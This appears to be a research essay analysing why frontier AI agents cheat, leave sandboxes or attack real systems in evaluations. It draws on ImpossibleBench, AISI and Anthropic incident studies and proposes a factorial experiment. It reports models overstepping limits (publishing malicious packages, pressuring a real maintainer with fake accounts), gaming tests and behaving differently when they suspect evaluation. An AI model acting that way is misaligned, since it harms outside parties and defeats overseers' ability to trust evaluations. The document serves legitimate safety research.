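So models often cheat on impossible tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. But impossibility alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats, since every task in the table is impossible and GPT-5's cheating rate still ranges from 1% to 92%.

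Access to the tests also matters, since cheating fell almost to zero when the agents could not see them. For the simplified agent described earlier, hiding the tests lowers *q*, the chance of getting the mark some other way, while *p* stays at zero. However, the benchmark counts only cheating that works, so an agent that tried and failed looks the same as one that never tried.

*ImpossibleBench* also has no comparison group. A model that passes the original, solvable version of a task may have done so honestly or by a shortcut, and the score doesn't show which. The benchmark therefore measures how often models cheat on impossible tasks, but not how much of that cheating happens because the tasks are impossible. And editing a test file is far milder than breaking into another company's servers.

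### Cheating on hacking tasks

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five frontier models AISI had checked tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. Examples include searching the internet for a solution and attacking the computer that runs the test.

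AISI ran each model 475 times and found cheating rates of about 8% to 14% across models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports cheating in 67 runs (14.1%) for GPT-5.4 and 37 runs (7.8%) for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used another language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

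GPT-5.4's 14% is not closely comparable with GPT-5's 76% on *ImpossibleBench*, because the models differ, one study counts attempts and the other successes, and editing a test file is much easier than most of the shortcuts in a cyber evaluation. The two figures therefore don't show that impossible tasks matter much more than a hacking setting.

AISI could get better evidence from data it already has by comparing cheating rates on its easy and hard tasks. Both have the same cyber framing, so any difference would have another cause, most likely difficulty or the length of the run. AISI has not published this comparison. It describes only one impossible task, the misconfigured challenge mentioned earlier.

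When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. Some of the cheating may have come from misunderstanding the task. A model told to break into one machine may not know whether the machine next to it is also a target, while the limits of a spreadsheet task are much clearer. Cyber framing could therefore increase unrequested hacking by making the limits of the task less clear, even if it doesn't make a model more inclined to break rules it understands.

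### OpenAI's production setup

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) of a released product. OpenAI's report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, the company's coding agent, in another.

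The tasks were still hacking tasks, and many were presumably still impossible. If the result holds, the right setup can prevent nearly all break-ins despite both factors.

But the production setup changes several things at once. The Codex system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. A different harness can also change which tools an agent has, how long it works and how it keeps track of earlier steps. To separate the effects of the prompt and the harness, OpenAI would have to test the new prompt with the old harness and the old prompt with the new one. The model might also behave better because the setup looks like real use instead of a test.

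Stricter prompt wording alone can greatly reduce cheating, though the effect may depend on the kind of task. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench.

OpenAI also gave no absolute rates, so a 100-fold fall could mean a drop from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 runs in the production setup would be expected to produce only one break-in.

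### Claude models that were told they had no internet access

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag tests. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None specified which systems were in scope.

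| Model | State of the assigned task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic is unsure what the intended solution was | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The target had shut down automatically | Broke into an unrelated outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
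| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | In the run Anthropic studied most, no flag after about 1,800 actions | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model had accidentally made its target unreachable | Tried to abort the task, could not, and broke into an outside system |

All of these were hacking tasks, and in at least two the model could no longer reach its target, so the incidents have the same problem as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's follow-up experiments are more informative. The company took the records of the first three incidents, edited what the model had just seen, and reran the model from that point many times.

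Evidence that the internet was real, presented just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

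Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about whether it had permission. It already accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was allowed to engage with the site. With more evidence that the company was real, the model still engaged at a rate of about two thirds. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and that remaining engagement was mostly harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

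In another experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made completion impossible. When the model had just lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. Later, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. In both cases, the task was equally impossible and equally clearly about hacking. An impossible task may therefore be much less dangerous if the model has an acceptable way to stop, at least early on.

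The timing of instructions also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a model already pursuing a plan tends to continue. Replays start from a record in which the model is already some way towards an attack, so they provide weaker evidence about what leads a model to begin an attack than about what stops it.

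### A real maintainer as the target

AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026 while testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the people involved as part of the test.

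Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident without internet access. Long-running agents periodically replace their full record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued attacking in every sample they observed, even with all 16 statements in the summary.

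They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and after that it attacked in only three of 25 samples. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition reduced attacks much more than facts about the target did. Instructions could therefore change the model's behaviour, but its willingness to attack a real person is still worrying, and three failures in 25 are a lot for an explicit ban.

This makes it look doubtful that the model attacks only because it wrongly believes everything is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the aim of finishing the task biases the model's reasoning about what is real. However, they had no access to its training and did not vary the task's difficulty or hacking setting, so the replay can't show whether either was the original cause.

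### New models in simulated versions of the incidents

Both organisations also built new scenarios and ran them from the start. Anthropic's hacking scenario was a capture-the-flag task that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Its coding scenarios were software, data and operations jobs that an agent could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. These are the closest equivalent here to *ImpossibleBench* for 2026 models. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts.

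| Model | Anthropic, hacking: severely harmful action | Anthropic, coding: attempt to leave the sandbox | AISI, hacking: attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not tested |
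| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of coding runs. Like OpenAI's cases from ordinary office work, the coding results show that models can cross a boundary even when their task doesn't involve hacking.

Anthropic's two columns measure different acts, leaving a sandbox and attacking an outside party, so the difference between them can't be treated as a framing effect. Sonnet 4.6 has a much higher rate in the coding column than in the hacking column, while the opposite is true of Mythos 5.1. A framing effect equally strong in every model would not produce that reversal. Mythos 5.1 may be unusually sensitive to cyber framing, or Anthropic's efforts to remove exploitable tasks from its training may have helped more with coding than with hacking.

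Absolute rates of harmful behaviour depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of Anthropic's hacking runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of AISI's. Anthropic's measure includes other acts, such as faking an identity, and its automated auditor is designed to draw out bad behaviour.

Results are even harder to interpret when models recognise a test, because this can bias their behaviour in either direction. In all the harmful runs in Anthropic's hacking scenario, the model had reasoned that something about the situation was fake, which was true. Recognising a simulation may therefore make harmful actions more likely, but recognising a test of its own conduct seems to make a model more careful. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi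 and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so limited ability may partly explain why.

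Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible hacking task, easy exploits and notes from other agents. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 had the same task and framing, so the extra training is the obvious cause of the difference. An impossible task with cyber framing was evidently not enough to make the production models attack.

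### The missing two-by-two experiment

None of these studies varies cyber framing and solvability separately in the same task, which would take four versions of the task. For example, the task could be to recover a document from a damaged archive. Two versions would describe this as a repair job for an office, and the other two as a capture-the-flag challenge with the document as the flag. Within each pair, only one version's archive would contain enough data to recover the document.

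Everything else should be the same across versions, including the tools, the computation, the stated limits and the permission to stop. Each version should also contain the same simulated server, which holds a copy of the document and which agents are told not to access. The researchers would count how often agents try to break into it. If only the cyber versions had hacking tools, a higher rate of attempts in those versions could mean only that breaking in was easier.

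The rates below are invented to show what different results would mean.

| Invented result | Ordinary, solvable | Ordinary, impossible | Cyber, solvable | Cyber, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only framing matters | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Only difficulty matters | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Both matter, independently | 5% | 20% | 20% | 54% |
| They matter only in combination | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

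The last row shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The row above, at 54%, shows no interaction in logits, since going from 5% to 20% adds about 1.56 logits and adding that twice to the starting rate gives 54%. It would count as an interaction in percentage points, because two increases of 15 points would bring the rate only to 35%. Researchers should therefore choose their scale before they see the results, or they could report an interaction that comes only from their choice of scale.

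For each of the two main effects, about 75 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%. Interactions need more data. If the last version came out at 75% instead of 54%, detecting the difference with the same probability would take roughly 350 runs of each version. The researchers would also need many different tasks, since hundreds of runs on one archive would show only how models behave on that archive.

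The researchers should compare attempts per hour of work as well as per run, because agents with solvable tasks often finish early. Adding a solvable but very hard version would show whether agents respond to impossibility itself or just to being stuck for a long time.

Anthropic already has scenarios for the two impossible versions, though they measure different behaviors. It could add a solvable copy of each, put the same off-limits server in all four, and run them on the ordinary Opus 4.8 and on the version trained to reward hack. That would also show whether such training makes a model break into the server in all four versions or mainly when it is stuck.
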